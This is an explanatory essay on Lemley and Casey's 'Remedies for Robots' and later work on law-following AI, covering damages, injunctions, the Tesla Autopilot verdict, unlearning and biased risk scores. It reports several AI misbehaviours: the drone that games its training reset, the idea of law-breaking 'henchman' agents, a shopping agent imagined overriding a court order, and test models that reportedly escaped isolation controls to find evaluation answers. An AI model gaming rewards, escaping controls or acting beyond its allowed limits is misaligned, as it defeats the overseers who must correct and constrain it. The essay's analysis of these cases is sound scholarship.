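# Lemley and Casey's "Remedies for Robots": damages, court orders and punishment when an AI system does the harm

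## What does "Remedies for Robots" ask, and what does the law of remedies assume?

Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey's *Remedies for Robots* (University of Chicago Law Review, 2019) asks what a court can usefully do once a machine has caused harm. Most earlier legal writing on robots dealt with liability, meaning who must answer for a harm and on what grounds. Lemley and Casey start later, after the injured person has won the lawsuit. The court then gives the winner a remedy, which can be money, an order, or both. Courts developed these remedies for defendants who fear loss, feel shame and understand what an order is for, and a machine may do none of these things.

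"Remedies for Robots" opens with a story from a 2014 conference talk. Engineers were training a self-flying drone to stay inside a circle and head for its center, and they rewarded it for good flights. It improved for a while, but then began to turn away from the center and fly out whenever it came near the edge. The engineers eventually realized that they had caused this by switching the drone off each time it left the circle and having someone carry it back inside to start again. The drone's algorithm had correctly learned that, from far enough out, leaving the circle was the best way to get back to the center.

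The drone had broken none of the rules it was running on. If it had hit a bystander on its way out, a judge would have had trouble deciding whom to punish, and for what. Nobody had intended or foreseen that flight, and the drone had no notion that leaving was wrong.

### What the winner gets

Substantive law determines who wins a case. The law of remedies addresses what Lemley and Casey phrase as "What do I get when I win?", and it applies to every field of law, from traffic accidents to stolen trade secrets. They follow the remedies scholar Douglas Laycock in dividing remedies into compensatory ones, which make up for a harm with money, and preventive ones, which discourage the harm, stop it before it happens or undo it.

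Laycock's other useful idea is the rightful position, which is where a party would be if the wrong had not happened. Compensatory damages put the plaintiff there. If a collision does $4,000 of damage to a parked car, its owner gets $4,000. Some remedies look to the defendant's rightful position instead. Disgorgement makes a wrongdoer hand over the profit from the wrong, even if the plaintiff would never have earned that money. A copyright infringer can lose profits this way, and a car thief must return the car even if he values it more than its owner does. An injunction, a court order to do something or to stop doing it, can restore either side to its rightful position, and courts can enforce it with penalties for contempt. Courts can also award punitive damages in addition to compensation, to punish and deter.

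These remedies depend on human psychology to very different degrees. Compensation hardly does, since the money makes up the plaintiff's loss however the payer feels. Disgorgement depends on it more, because losing the entire profit from a wrong can deter people more than paying a larger sum in damages, though only the amount matters to a machine that maximizes profit. The threat of prison works because people dread prison, and punitive damages express public anger to someone who can understand it. An injunction relies on its reader to grasp its purpose and fear being held in contempt. As Lemley and Casey point out, a sanction deters a machine only if somebody has built it into the calculation the machine uses to choose.

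### What counts as a robot, and who stands in for it

The legal scholar Ryan Calo had described robots as things that have bodies, behave in ways nobody specified, and strike people as social actors. Lemley and Casey's definition does not require a body. It covers "any hardware or software system exhibiting intelligent behavior", which includes chatbots as well as self-driving cars. With some hesitation, they also include COMPAS, a statistical tool that predicts whether offenders will commit new crimes. In a companion article, *You Might Be a Robot* (2019), they doubt that a right definition exists and advise lawmakers to regulate behavior instead of things.

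Much of the difficulty comes from machine learning. Programmers used to write a robot's rules by hand. With machine learning, they set a goal and the system works out its own rules from examples. Those rules can be wrong in ways that are hard to spot. In the 1990s, researchers trained a system on hospital records to predict pneumonia patients' risk of death, and it learned to rate asthmatics as lower risk. The pattern in the records was real, because hospitals had been sending asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment improved their chances of survival. The researchers caught the error because their model was simple enough to inspect.

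Lemley and Casey sort the harms robots cause into six kinds: unavoidable harms, such as a crash that no braking could prevent; deliberate least-cost harms, where the system picks the least bad of several injuries; harms from defects; harms from misuse; unforeseen harms, such as when the drone's detour became dangerous; and systemic harms, such as insurance pricing that keeps poor drivers in poverty.

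The robot itself is still not a defendant. A federal appeals court remarked in 1984 that "robots cannot be sued", and robots have no money to pay a judgment. (Lemley and Casey allow one exception, a shopping program that Swiss police "arrested" after it had spent its $100 allowance of Bitcoin on the black market.) Punishing a robot or giving it orders therefore means making its maker, owner or operator pay or comply. Finding the right one can be hard, because one company may have designed the system, another gathered its training data and a third run it, and each will blame the others. An owner ordered to change a robot's behavior often has neither the skill nor the legal right to alter its software.

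In *How to Sue a Robot* (2018), Roger Michalski proposed letting people sue the robot itself. He starts from the history of corporations. American courts once looked through a corporation to its owners; in 1809, for example, the Supreme Court held that a corporation was "certainly not a citizen" for purposes of access to the federal courts. By 1844 the Court was treating a corporation as an artificial person with its own home state. Michalski thinks the legal status of robots might change in the same way. He considers existing models, including the employee, the subsidiary, the child and the animal, finds that none fits, and argues for a new category of litigant that borrows a little from several. His proposal deals with procedure, such as which court has power over the case. An injured person would not have to find the right company to start a lawsuit, but would still collect nothing after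 winning if the robot had no assets.

### Ban or price

The article's central argument depends on two ways of reading a legal rule. On the normative view, the rule prohibits conduct. The state would stop every driver from running a red light if it could, and it fines the ones it catches because it cannot watch every intersection. On the economic view, the law only attaches consequences to choices, so a fine is a price, and anyone willing to pay it may run the light. Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a justice of the US Supreme Court, gave the best-known illustration of this view in 1897. He wrote that anyone who wants to know the law and nothing else must look at it as a "bad man" does, who cares only about the material consequences.

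Most people are not bad men in Holmes's sense, since they have reasons besides liability not to kill. Lemley and Casey cite a 1984 Ohio case about a fatal motorcycle accident, which happened around the time a new statute widened what a victim's family could recover. The court reasoned that no one could expect the defendant to have behaved differently because of the change. Companies are closer to Holmes's bad man, since no court can jail a company. Casey had already made this comparison in *Amoral Machines* (2017), where he argued that profit-seeking firms that design autonomous systems will care less about philosophers' moral puzzles than about their predicted liability.

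The step from the firm to the machine runs through programming. A person can go through life without deciding whether a red light is a prohibition or a price. A programmer has to choose, because Lemley and Casey see only two basic ways to give a computer a rule:

- An absolute ban, of the form "if the light is red, do not enter the intersection".
- A weight, meaning a negative number that counts against crossing when the system compares its options. If the number is infinite, no gain can outweigh it and the weight works as a ban. If it is finite, it is a price.

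A ban is attractive because the machine obeys it every time. But people understand "don't run a red light" to allow exceptions when there is a good reason and the road is clear, while a coded ban contains only the exceptions that somebody thought of and wrote down. That may be enough in a warehouse, but on a city street there are more situations than anyone can list. And if a system has learned its own rules, engineers cannot reliably predict how a ban will interact with them. A designer might try to rank the bans, so that the passenger's life comes before the traffic light, but would still have to decide how much risk to the passenger justifies crossing. Any sensible answer is a matter of degree, so it has to be coded as a weight.

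Some invented numbers show the difference. Let the fine for running a red light be $300, let the chance that the police catch the car be 2%, and let crossing add $5 of expected accident cost. The price of crossing is then

0.02 × $300 + $5 = $11.

A car programmed to value the time saved at $15 will cross at every such red light, because it comes out $4 ahead each time. At that rate of detection, only a fine above $500 would stop it. Suppose instead that a truck with failed brakes is approaching from behind, and the expected loss from staying put is $100,000. A car that treats the fine as a price will move out of the way at once, while a car forbidden to cross on red will wait for green and be hit.

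Lemley and Casey conclude that real-world robots will mostly decide by weighing outcomes. A few people obey the law only when breaking it would cost them more, and Lemley and Casey write that this will be "definitionally true of robots" unless someone programs them otherwise. They therefore think remedies should aim chiefly at cost internalization, which means making whoever causes a harm bear its cost, so that they consider it when deciding what to do. But they don't want every law to become a price. They would keep separate remedies meant to stop conduct altogether, even if some defendants will treat those as a cost of doing business too.

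### Models that read ordinary language

All this assumes that someone must turn a rule into code before a machine can follow it. That was reasonable in 2019. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) list Lemley and Casey's article among the works that treat legal compliance as hard-coding particular rules, and they argue that progress in AI has undermined this view. By 2025, the leading models could reason about laws in ordinary language "with some reliability", without translation into code, and could search for current statutes and cases.

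In the truck example, a model that has learned from human writing what people mean by "stop at red lights" can supply an exception that nobody wrote down. The rule then no longer needs a complete list of exceptions, and it doesn't have to become a number that the machine weighs against saved minutes.

O'Keefe and colleagues want to build on this with AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. Their agents would have "a strong motivation to obey the law" and would refuse an illegal act even when it served the person they work for. They call the opposite design an AI henchman, an agent that is loyal to its user and breaks the law whenever the gain is worth the risk. It acts like Holmes's bad man, but on its user's behalf. The proposal has a precedent in the law of agency, which, according to *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), assumes that human agents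 keep their own duty to obey the law whatever their principal wants. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) suggests, in the terms of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, that an AI system might take an "internal point of view" and accept the law as a standard for its conduct, whereas the bad man merely avoids sanctions. More than forty scholars spent three days on the idea in August 2025, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026).

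AI companies already train models on written principles. OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave, and in October 2026 OpenAI rebuilt it around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment for situations "their instructions don't explicitly address", as in the truck example. The Spec also has elements of both the ban and the price. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and also considering the foreseeable consequences of an action.

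A defender of Lemley and Casey can fairly reply that the numbers are still there but hidden. A written principle shapes a model through training. Broadly, the model produces answers, people or other models score them against the principle, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely, but not certain. OpenAI concedes that its current models do not yet fully live up to the new Spec and is exploring new training methods, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), reads the document as a statement of the company's aspirations. He also complains that many of its new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model anything about hard cases, and hard cases are where unwritten exceptions matter. O'Keefe and colleagues agree that loyal agents will not follow the law by default.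 They also leave open whether a law-following agent may sometimes do what it judges might be illegal, which would allow some weighing of risks.

The reply is right about certainty, but it does not make the trained model a bad man, because rewards in training differ from a price at the intersection. The car in the example compares $11 with $15 each time it meets a red light, so a higher fine changes its behavior as soon as someone enters the new figure. A language model acts on dispositions it learned in training, and doubling the fine does not change them until a developer retrains the model or the new figure appears in what it reads. A court can therefore be less sure that such a model will obey than it could be with a coded ban, and it has less leverage through fines than it would with a coded price. The older dilemma still holds for much of what Lemley and Casey call robots. COMPAS cannot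 read a statute, so whoever maintains it still has to put the law into its formula.

An AI agent that can read the law might obey it or only take it into account, depending largely on how its developer builds it. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that there may be a market for "henchmen", meaning agents that would break the law for their users.

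## Can damages and punishment make a machine behave better?

Money can change a machine's behavior only if the people who build, own or run it expect to pay and alter the machine as a result. Deterrence depends on that change, but compensation doesn't, since an injured person who receives $100,000 is better off even if the robot never improves. The choice of who pays therefore affects both whether the victim collects and how the machine behaves afterward.

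### Who pays

When a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, one company had arguably designed, trained and operated the system. Lemley and Casey treat that as an easy case. Assigning responsibility would be harder if a passenger drone crashed because of software that a second company had added after the sale. Courts commonly don't hold a manufacturer liable for modifications it did not intend, so the claim would be against the second company. If the code is open source, it may have many authors. Outsiders can also contribute to the harm, as when Twitter users baited Microsoft's chatbot Tay into racist posts. And if a system keeps learning from use, nobody may ever work out whose contribution caused the harm.

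Some of these people cannot pay. Suppose a hobbyist who has only $20,000 runs an AI agent that could do $100,000 of damage. He can lose at most $20,000, so he will take too little care even if he is certain a court would hold him liable. Lemley and Casey expect more defendants like him as AI becomes easier to build, which is a reason to consider the manufacturer's liability as well as the user's.

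Lawmakers have since settled part of this. Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm can no longer argue in defense that the AI acted autonomously. That removes an obvious excuse for companies whose agents act without step-by-step instructions. But the statute does not divide damages between a developer and its business customer, and each can still argue that the other was at fault or that the harm was unforeseeable.

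The European Union's new Product Liability Directive does more to identify who must pay. It covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer must pay for death, injury, property damage and certain losses of data caused by a defect, even if it was not careless. A company that substantially modifies a product takes on the manufacturer's liability. Where several companies are liable, the victim can claim the whole sum from any of them, so the victim can still be paid if one company goes bankrupt. The victim must still prove a defect, although a court can presume one if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence. The directive does not cover purely financial loss, such as savings wasted by a person's AI agent.

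### The Hand formula and its obstacles

American lawyers often explain negligence with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A precaution costs B (for "burden"). Without it, there is a probability P of a loss of size L. Leaving the precaution out is careless if

B < P × L.

Suppose a $3,000 sensor would stop a delivery robot from hitting anyone. Without the sensor, the robot has a 1% chance of causing a $500,000 injury over its working life. The expected harm is 0.01 × $500,000 = $5,000, so leaving out the sensor is negligent. If the sensor cost $8,000, leaving it out would be reasonable, and under a negligence rule the injured person would get nothing.

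Strict liability makes the company pay in both cases, so it will buy the sensor at $3,000 to avoid $5,000 of expected damages. If the sensor costs $8,000, the company will go without it and pay for the injuries. It takes the same precautions as under a negligence rule, but the victim always gets paid and no jury has to decide whether a robot behaved "reasonably".

A machine could in principle do this calculation better than any person. Lemley and Casey call such a machine *rabota economicus*, after the perfectly rational *homo economicus* of economics textbooks, and explain why it will be hard to build. One obstacle is that the law influences the machine only through the company that pays the damages, and the company will count a cost only if it expects to be held liable. A developer who wrongly believes that the operator will pay leaves the sensor out.

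Harms are also hard to foresee and price. Engineers would have to list what could go wrong, estimate how likely each outcome is and put a dollar figure on it, even for losses such as privacy that have no clear market price. Juries set damages only after an injury, and they disagree widely about how to convert its severity into dollars.

The third obstacle is that liability is only one of a company's costs. Customers may refuse to buy a car that would sacrifice its driver to save a pedestrian, and the lost sales could far exceed any damages the company avoids. A company may also accept some injuries to reach a market first. Even if a company wants to count its legal costs properly, its programmers may know little about liability and resent the lawyers who do.

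Some machines also have goals unrelated to money. A parole algorithm may minimize repeat offenses, and a surgical robot may maximize successful operations. If the machine's calculation doesn't include fines, a larger fine won't change its behavior. Someone first has to decide how to weigh legal costs against surgical success.

### Harm that goes undetected

A company that expects to escape liability most of the time will discount the damages it might have to pay. The standard economic answer, associated with Gary Becker, is to raise the award as the chance of detection falls:

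award = harm ÷ probability of detection.

If a robot does $100,000 of harm and courts catch one case in four, the award should be $400,000. The company then expects to pay $100,000 per incident (0.25 × $400,000), which equals the harm. In each award, $100,000 compensates the victim and the other $300,000 is punitive damages.

Raising penalties to offset a low chance of being caught can seem unfair to human offenders. A 10% chance of ten years in prison might deter as well as one certain year, but it treats the few who are caught very harshly. Lemley and Casey think the idea may be "tailor-made for robots", since a machine can multiply a penalty by its probability and few people will worry about fairness between robots. A company still has to pay the award, though, and a small developer may be unable to pay four times the harm.

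The method also needs an accurate detection rate. Suppose courts assume they catch one case in four but actually catch every case. The company now expects to pay $400,000 per incident, so it will spend $150,000 on a precaution that prevents $100,000 of harm. Society loses $50,000 each time. If courts catch only one case in ten, the same award makes the expected cost $40,000, and the company will reject precautions that cost more than that, even if they would prevent $100,000 of harm.

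Nobody knows how often harms caused by new technology are detected. A crash is hard to miss, but a parole algorithm that wrongly denies release to Black prisoners may leave no single visible injury. Its owner has reasons to keep quiet, and the bias may show up only in statistics on thousands of decisions. Lemley and Casey add that large corporate cover-ups often fail because so many people know about them, but a robotics company may be able to limit a secret to fewer people.

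*What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough idea of how seldom harm ends in payment. The study examined 1,060 incidents in a public repository of AI failures and controversies, and found legal action in 176 (16.6%), penalties such as fines in 114 (10.75%) and compensation in 65 (6.13%). The most common response, in 541 cases, was a public statement from whoever was responsible. A language model did most of the coding, and it agreed with human coders on 87% of the actions in a test sample. The compensation figure does not justify multiplying damages by sixteen, because not every incident was a legal wrong, some lawsuits were still running, and news reports miss private settlements.

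*Visible to the Court* (Yu and Hutson, 2026) examines 559 US federal court opinions in which AI played a central part. Only 38 mainly concerned harmful conduct such as negligence. Another 217 dealt with the use of AI in litigation, for instance to write court filings, and 135 with intellectual property. Yu and Hutson do not calculate how many claims got a ruling on the merits, but they describe several ways a case can end earlier. A contract may send the dispute to private arbitration, or a court may find that the plaintiff has shown no concrete injury. In *Force v. Facebook*, an appeals court held that a federal statute protecting online platforms barred claims over Facebook's recommendation of content linked to terrorist attacks, so it did not decide whether the algorithm had caused harm. The sample leaves out state courts, which hear most American injury suits, so it probably understates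 how often people sue over physical harm.

Undetected wrongs weaken disgorgement even more. Say a trading program can make $50,000 by breaking the law, and the court will take exactly that profit if it finds out. With a detection probability p, the program's expected gain is

(1 − p) × $50,000.

At p = 0.5 the expected gain is $25,000, so a program that counts only money breaks the law. The gain falls to zero only if p = 1, and even then the program has no financial reason to obey the law. The pain of losing everything helps deter people, but it isn't part of the program's calculation.

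A practical advantage of disgorgement is that a court can count the profit afterward and doesn't have to predict injuries. It suits wrongs the law wants to stop altogether, such as stealing trade secrets. It makes little sense for accidents, because when a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, there is no profit to take away.

### The price of a life

A machine needs a value for L to apply Hand's formula when the loss is a human life. If L were infinite, the formula would rule out driving altogether, because every trip carries some risk of death. US agencies generally used figures of about $6 million to $9 million when Lemley and Casey were writing, while courts typically awarded a fraction of that for a wrongful death. Human drivers never have to name a figure, but a company that programs a car may have to write one down, and the plaintiff's lawyers can then find it.

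Juries tend to punish companies for such calculations. The best-known example is the Ford Pinto, a 1970s car whose maker faced public outrage over internal documents that weighed deaths against costs. Suppose a carmaker values a life at $9 million and rejects a $12 million redesign expected to save one. Someone dies, the jury learns of the calculation, and it adds $50 million in punitive damages. If engineers raise their figure to the new expected cost of $59 million per death, the next car will avoid tiny risks at enormous expense. If they keep using $9 million, they can expect a jury to punish the company again. Lemley and Casey call the problem "recursive" because punishing a company for calculating the cost of a death raises the cost it has to calculate next time.

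Lemley and Casey argue more broadly that courts have always made these trade-offs without saying so openly. Jurors bargain in private over the value of an injury. Lemley and Casey suspect that judges consider a defendant's sex when they predict future crime, because men reoffend more, though no judge would admit it. An algorithm that does the same leaves a record. They expect such records will sometimes expose prejudice and careless economics, and sometimes only force people to look at failings they cannot correct.

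### Punishing the robot itself

In *Revenge against Robots* (2018), Christina Mulligan imagines a society in which a generous charity quickly pays everyone hit by a car, while the driver walks away and never thinks of it again. Many victims would still feel that something was missing. Mulligan calls it satisfaction, meaning that the victim regains standing relative to the wrongdoer. Revenge is one way to get it. She argues that when an autonomous robot does the harm, people may direct their anger at the robot, and punishing its manufacturer may then leave them unsatisfied.

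Lemley and Casey accept that the urge to punish a robot is real, but they think acting on it is wasteful. They compare it to "kicking a puppy that can't understand why it's being hurt". They also quote the philosopher Peter Asaro, who argues that punishing a machine is the same as fixing it, since both change what it pursues. On that view, an engineer with access to the code doesn't need to use punishment, which is the clumsier method.

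The psychology research Mulligan cites only partly supports her. In one study, revenge satisfied people when the offender both suffered and recognized that he was suffering because of what he had done, which a smashed delivery robot can't recognize. Another study found that punishing someone can prolong bad feelings, because the punisher keeps thinking about the offender. Other research she describes suggests gentler ways to satisfy victims, such as an apology or a public finding that the victim was right. People who told their own story in court tended to feel better about the result, even though they often received less money.

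That research also raises a problem for Lemley and Casey's suggestion that cases about robots might eventually move out of court and into a compensation scheme or social insurance. This would resemble Mulligan's imaginary charity, and victims would lose the hearing and the public judgment as well as the punishment. A scheme could keep some of the benefit by letting victims speak and publishing its findings, without punishing a machine.

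In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch draw on the way the law already convicts corporations to argue that convicting an AI system could be coherent and could bring some benefits, including official condemnation. They still reject the idea, because modest changes to the laws that govern people would address the problem with fewer drawbacks.

### Less blame, better comparisons

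Lemley and Casey want the law to focus less on moral fault when a robot causes an accident and more on making someone bear the cost. They would still compare each side's conduct when a human is involved. In most collisions between autonomous and human-driven cars when they wrote, the human driver hit the autonomous car, often because it had done something lawful but unexpected, such as stopping fully at an intersection. If the robot's maker had to pay for those crashes too, careless drivers would not bear the cost of the harm they cause. Comparative negligence avoids this by dividing the loss according to each side's share of responsibility.

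Lemley and Casey also propose measuring a robot against others of its type. Ordinary negligence law compares people with other people, and people improve slowly. A "robotic reasonableness" test could protect cars that are much safer than average from liability, or hold makers liable if their cars lag behind. The standard would rise as rivals improved. The test would work less well where every maker had neglected the same danger, because none would be behind the others.

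Finally, Lemley and Casey would limit the role of juries in deciding remedies, and in some cases eliminate it. They think punitive damages make sense only where ordinary compensation gives defendants too little reason to take care. If courts undercompensate victims, they would correct the compensation instead of adding a multiplier. This fits awkwardly with their interest in Becker's approach, because fully compensating victims who sue does nothing about harms nobody detects.

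### Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida case challenges most of these ideas. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, engaged. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

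In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible. Its share of the compensatory damages was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. The trial judge, Beth Bloom, upheld the verdict in February 2026.

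The verdict divided responsibility by comparative negligence, much as Lemley and Casey recommend. The size of the award shows why they doubt that engineers can price harm in advance. Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026) reports that Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement before losing four times as much. The verdict also came more than six years after the crash, which is late for a price signal to anyone designing the car in 2019.

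Tesla appealed, and several outside groups filed briefs supporting it in July 2026. Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least cap the punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The cap would cut the punitive damages from $200 million to about $128 million. Under Becker's formula, Tesla's full bill of $242.6 million is the right deterrent for $42.6 million of harm if courts catch about 18% of such cases. The capped bill would be right if courts catch exactly 25%, the same rate as in the $400,000 example.

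No one has shown which rate is closer to the truth. A fatal crash is public, which suggests a high one, but the evidence of what the car was doing can stay hidden. In October 2025 Bloom penalized Tesla for violations she found "willful". The company had told the plaintiffs that certain crash data did not exist, and an outside researcher later retrieved it. Lemley and Casey expected autonomous vehicles to make fault easier to establish because they record everything, but that works only if the company hands over the recordings.

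Tesla's supporters argue mostly about blame. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) stresses that the jury held the driver mainly responsible, and argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to punish. The plaintiffs' case concerned decisions by people at Tesla, including how they marketed Autopilot and which safeguards they left out, so any moral fault would obviously lie with people. Lemley and Casey's case for dropping moral fault is stronger when a machine does something that nobody designed or could have expected.

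The dispute over missing safeguards also shows that a comparison with similar robots can depend on what is compared. The plaintiffs said the car should have limited Autopilot to suitable roads, used a camera to check that the driver was watching, and braked automatically for hazards outside its lane. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, answers in its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that these features were not standard in 2019 and that no car of that year would have prevented the crash. It adds that braking for objects outside the lane could make a car stop for threats that don't exist and cause collisions from behind. If the test compares features, and the Chamber is right about them, Tesla passes. But Lemley and Casey's test is about how safe a robot is, so crash rates for Autopilot and rival systems on similar roads would be better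 evidence.

Florida's Senate Bill 1616 would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages only in narrow circumstances, but it died in committee in March 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending, and its latest entry is for the July briefs.

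## Can a court order an AI system to change its behavior?

Damages influence a machine only through the people who pay them, so it may seem simpler for a court to order the behavior it wants. Lemley and Casey see an advantage in such orders because a machine will follow one every time once programmers have written it into the code. People can ignore an injunction, and large companies often struggle to carry one out even under threat of severe penalties. If a judge forbade a company's self-driving cars to exceed the speed limit, for example, no car running the updated software would speed.

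Perfect obedience helps only if the order is a good one, and judges will find it hard to write one.

### Exceptions nobody wrote down

People read unstated exceptions into court orders, as they do with red lights. If a judge forbids a landowner to cut lumber, no court will punish him for cutting down a rotten tree that is about to fall on the neighbor's house.

However, a car coded never to cross a double yellow line won't swerve across it to avoid a child unless someone has written in that exception. Avoiding a squirrel probably isn't worth a serious risk of a head-on collision, so the programmer has to weigh outcomes. Lemley and Casey point out that the court is then back to pricing harms, which it had hoped to avoid by issuing an order.

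A judge also has to consider how the machine will reach the result. The engineers who trained the drone didn't think to forbid it from leaving the circle, and judges know less about software than engineers do. Programmers may also misread the law when they turn an order into code. American courts have usually avoided supervising product design and have refused, for example, to tell Google how to rank its search results. Lemley and Casey think the same caution makes sense for robots, at least while the industry is young.

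A model that reads ordinary language can make the exception for the child, but it can also make one that the judge would have rejected. Suppose a court forbids a company's shopping agent to buy from a certain pharmacy, and a customer urgently needs a medicine that only that pharmacy stocks. A human assistant might buy it and explain later. If the agent reasons the same way, it may make thousands of such purchases before anyone reviews the first.

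An AI system can also understand an instruction and still not follow it. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that models in testing had reached the internet despite controls meant to isolate them, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). OpenAI said the agents were looking for answers to their evaluation tasks instead of keeping to their assigned roles. Like the drone, they found a route their developers did not intend, even though they were better at understanding language.

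### Who can change the system

A court will most likely direct its order at the system's owner, such as a police department that uses a discriminatory prediction tool. Lemley and Casey write that if the owner can't alter the software, the court may only be able to make the owner ask the vendor for a change, or bar the owner from using the tool until it complies.

The developer has access to the code but may not know how to remove the behavior. If programmers had written a parole tool with a rule that added points for a prisoner's race, they could delete the rule. A tool that learned from past records may contain no such rule and might instead give weight to the street where a prisoner grew up, which in a segregated city largely reveals race. Lemley and Casey are less worried about a factor that correlates with race but is the real cause of a difference in crime rates. If poverty explains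 why one group commits more crimes, a tool that uses family poverty isn't using it as a stand-in for race, although people may still object to punishing the poor more harshly. An order not to consider race would permit both tools. To tell them apart, a court would need evidence of why a factor predicts crime, which a list of the tool's inputs would not provide.

Lemley and Casey warned in 2019 that making a system "unlearn" something might be impossible, depending on how it learns. Unlearning means removing the effect of particular data or abilities from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Deleting a training example from the company's files does not change the model. Each example slightly adjusts many of the numbers that determine a neural network's output, and later examples adjust the same numbers again, so the effect of any one example is difficult to remove.

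Retraining a model without a particular training example removes that example's influence, but for a large model this can cost about as much as the original training. Cheaper methods adjust the finished model until it stops giving the unwanted answer. But the information may remain in the model and can reappear when a user words a question differently or someone trains the model further. Even full retraining may not satisfy the court, because the new model can learn the same behavior from the remaining data.

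The court would therefore depend on tests, and tests leave some doubt. Suppose a company asks its corrected model 3,000 questions, drawn at random from ordinary use, and the forbidden behavior never appears. If the true rate of the behavior is p, the probability of such a clean result is

(1 − p)^3000.

This falls to about 5% when p is 0.1%, so the court can be fairly confident that the behavior occurs less than once in a thousand answers. A model that answers a million questions a day could still produce almost 1,000 violations daily. The court also learns little from the test about users who deliberately try to bring the behavior back, since their questions are not typical. A company could prove that it had met an order setting a maximum rate on a defined test, but it could never prove that it had met an order that the model must never do something.

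### The gender-blind risk score

An order can also do harm when the company follows it exactly. If a court orders self-driving cars never to hit a pedestrian, the cars might stay off city streets and crowd onto the freeways to avoid a very small chance of killing someone, even if the extra traffic jams do a great deal of harm.

Lemley and Casey consider biased algorithms one of the strongest cases for an injunction, but they give an example in which the obvious order backfires. Courts use risk scores to help decide which defendants to release before trial. Men reoffend more often than women, so a system trained on past cases will give them higher risk scores. A judge who discovered this would probably order the developer to ignore gender.

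Some invented numbers show what happens next. Suppose 80% of defendants are men, 40% of the men reoffend, and 20% of the women do. If the score has no other information, it has to give everyone the average:

0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 20% = 36%.

This understates the men's risk by 4 percentage points and overstates the women's by 16. If a judge detains everyone with a score above 30%, out of 1,000 defendants she will detain all 200 women, 160 of whom would not have reoffended. With the original score, she would release every woman and detain every man, which is also hard to defend as equal treatment. A real score would also use facts such as age and criminal record. These would distinguish people within each group, but the blind score would still overstate women's risk if women reoffend less than men with the same record. Lemley and Casey base their claim that ignoring gender discriminates against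 women on a 2018 study in which Matthew DeMichele and colleagues examined the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial risk score, in Kentucky.

A judge might instead order that the score not overstate the risk of either sex. To comply, the developer would have to take gender into account, which the first order forbids. The court has to decide which kind of equality the law requires before writing either order, and improving the software won't settle that question. Lemley and Casey accept that a court may still prefer the gender-blind score, because the training data reflect existing bias or because the Constitution rules out using gender even when the difference is real. The score would then reflect the society we want rather than the one we have, and it might predict crime less well.

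Lemley and Casey add that a court should compare a flawed AI system with whatever would replace it. If a judge bans a predictive policing tool, officers go back to relying on their own instincts, and some officers are racist. Judges may be too quick to ban the tool because it is new, while leaving the older and possibly worse practice in place.

### Ordering a result

Courts would usually rather forbid a change than order one, since forbidding it leaves things as they are. That distinction means little for software, because engineers have to redesign the system in both cases. Lemley and Casey suggest that courts name the result they want and let the company work out how to achieve it. Courts expect prompt obedience, but Lemley and Casey would allow time for testing, because code written in a hurry is often bad and nobody should put a self-driving car on the road with untested changes.

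A rule of federal procedure requires an injunction to state its terms specifically and describe the required or forbidden acts in reasonable detail. Appeals courts have struck down orders that only told a defendant not to discriminate, or not to discharge waste in violation of the Clean Water Act. A judge therefore can't just order that a carmaker obey the law or that its cars not run over children. Lemley and Casey give an example of an order that might be specific enough, which would require the car to stop if the chance that a pedestrian is about to enter the intersection is greater than 0.2%.

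That figure contains a price. A car that weighs costs will stop when the probability of a pedestrian, p, times the cost of failing to stop for one, H, exceeds the cost of stopping, c. If the two sides are equal at p = 0.002, then

H ÷ c = 1 ÷ 0.002 = 500.

The judge has in effect decided that failing to stop for a pedestrian is 500 times as bad as making an unnecessary stop. Someone could reasonably argue for 5,000, and a judge has no special expertise in choosing between the two numbers.

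The car also makes the probability estimate itself, so a company could technically obey the order with software that underestimates the probability. A court could check the estimates against how often pedestrians entered the intersection. If the car estimated a 0.1% chance on each of 10,000 approaches, about 10 pedestrians should have entered. If 40 did, the real chance was about 0.4% and the car should have stopped.

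American courts have already learned how hard it is to supervise a complicated system. Judges who tried to reform prisons and school districts often began with general orders. When these failed, they ordered specific payments, set detailed rules, and appointed special masters, outside officials who oversaw the institution for the court. Lemley and Casey can imagine a judge adjusting an algorithm in the same gradual way, but the prison and school orders are among the most criticized injunctions, and courts may not want to repeat them. In 1996 the Supreme Court overturned an order covering Arizona's whole prison system because it went beyond the injuries the prisoners had proved.

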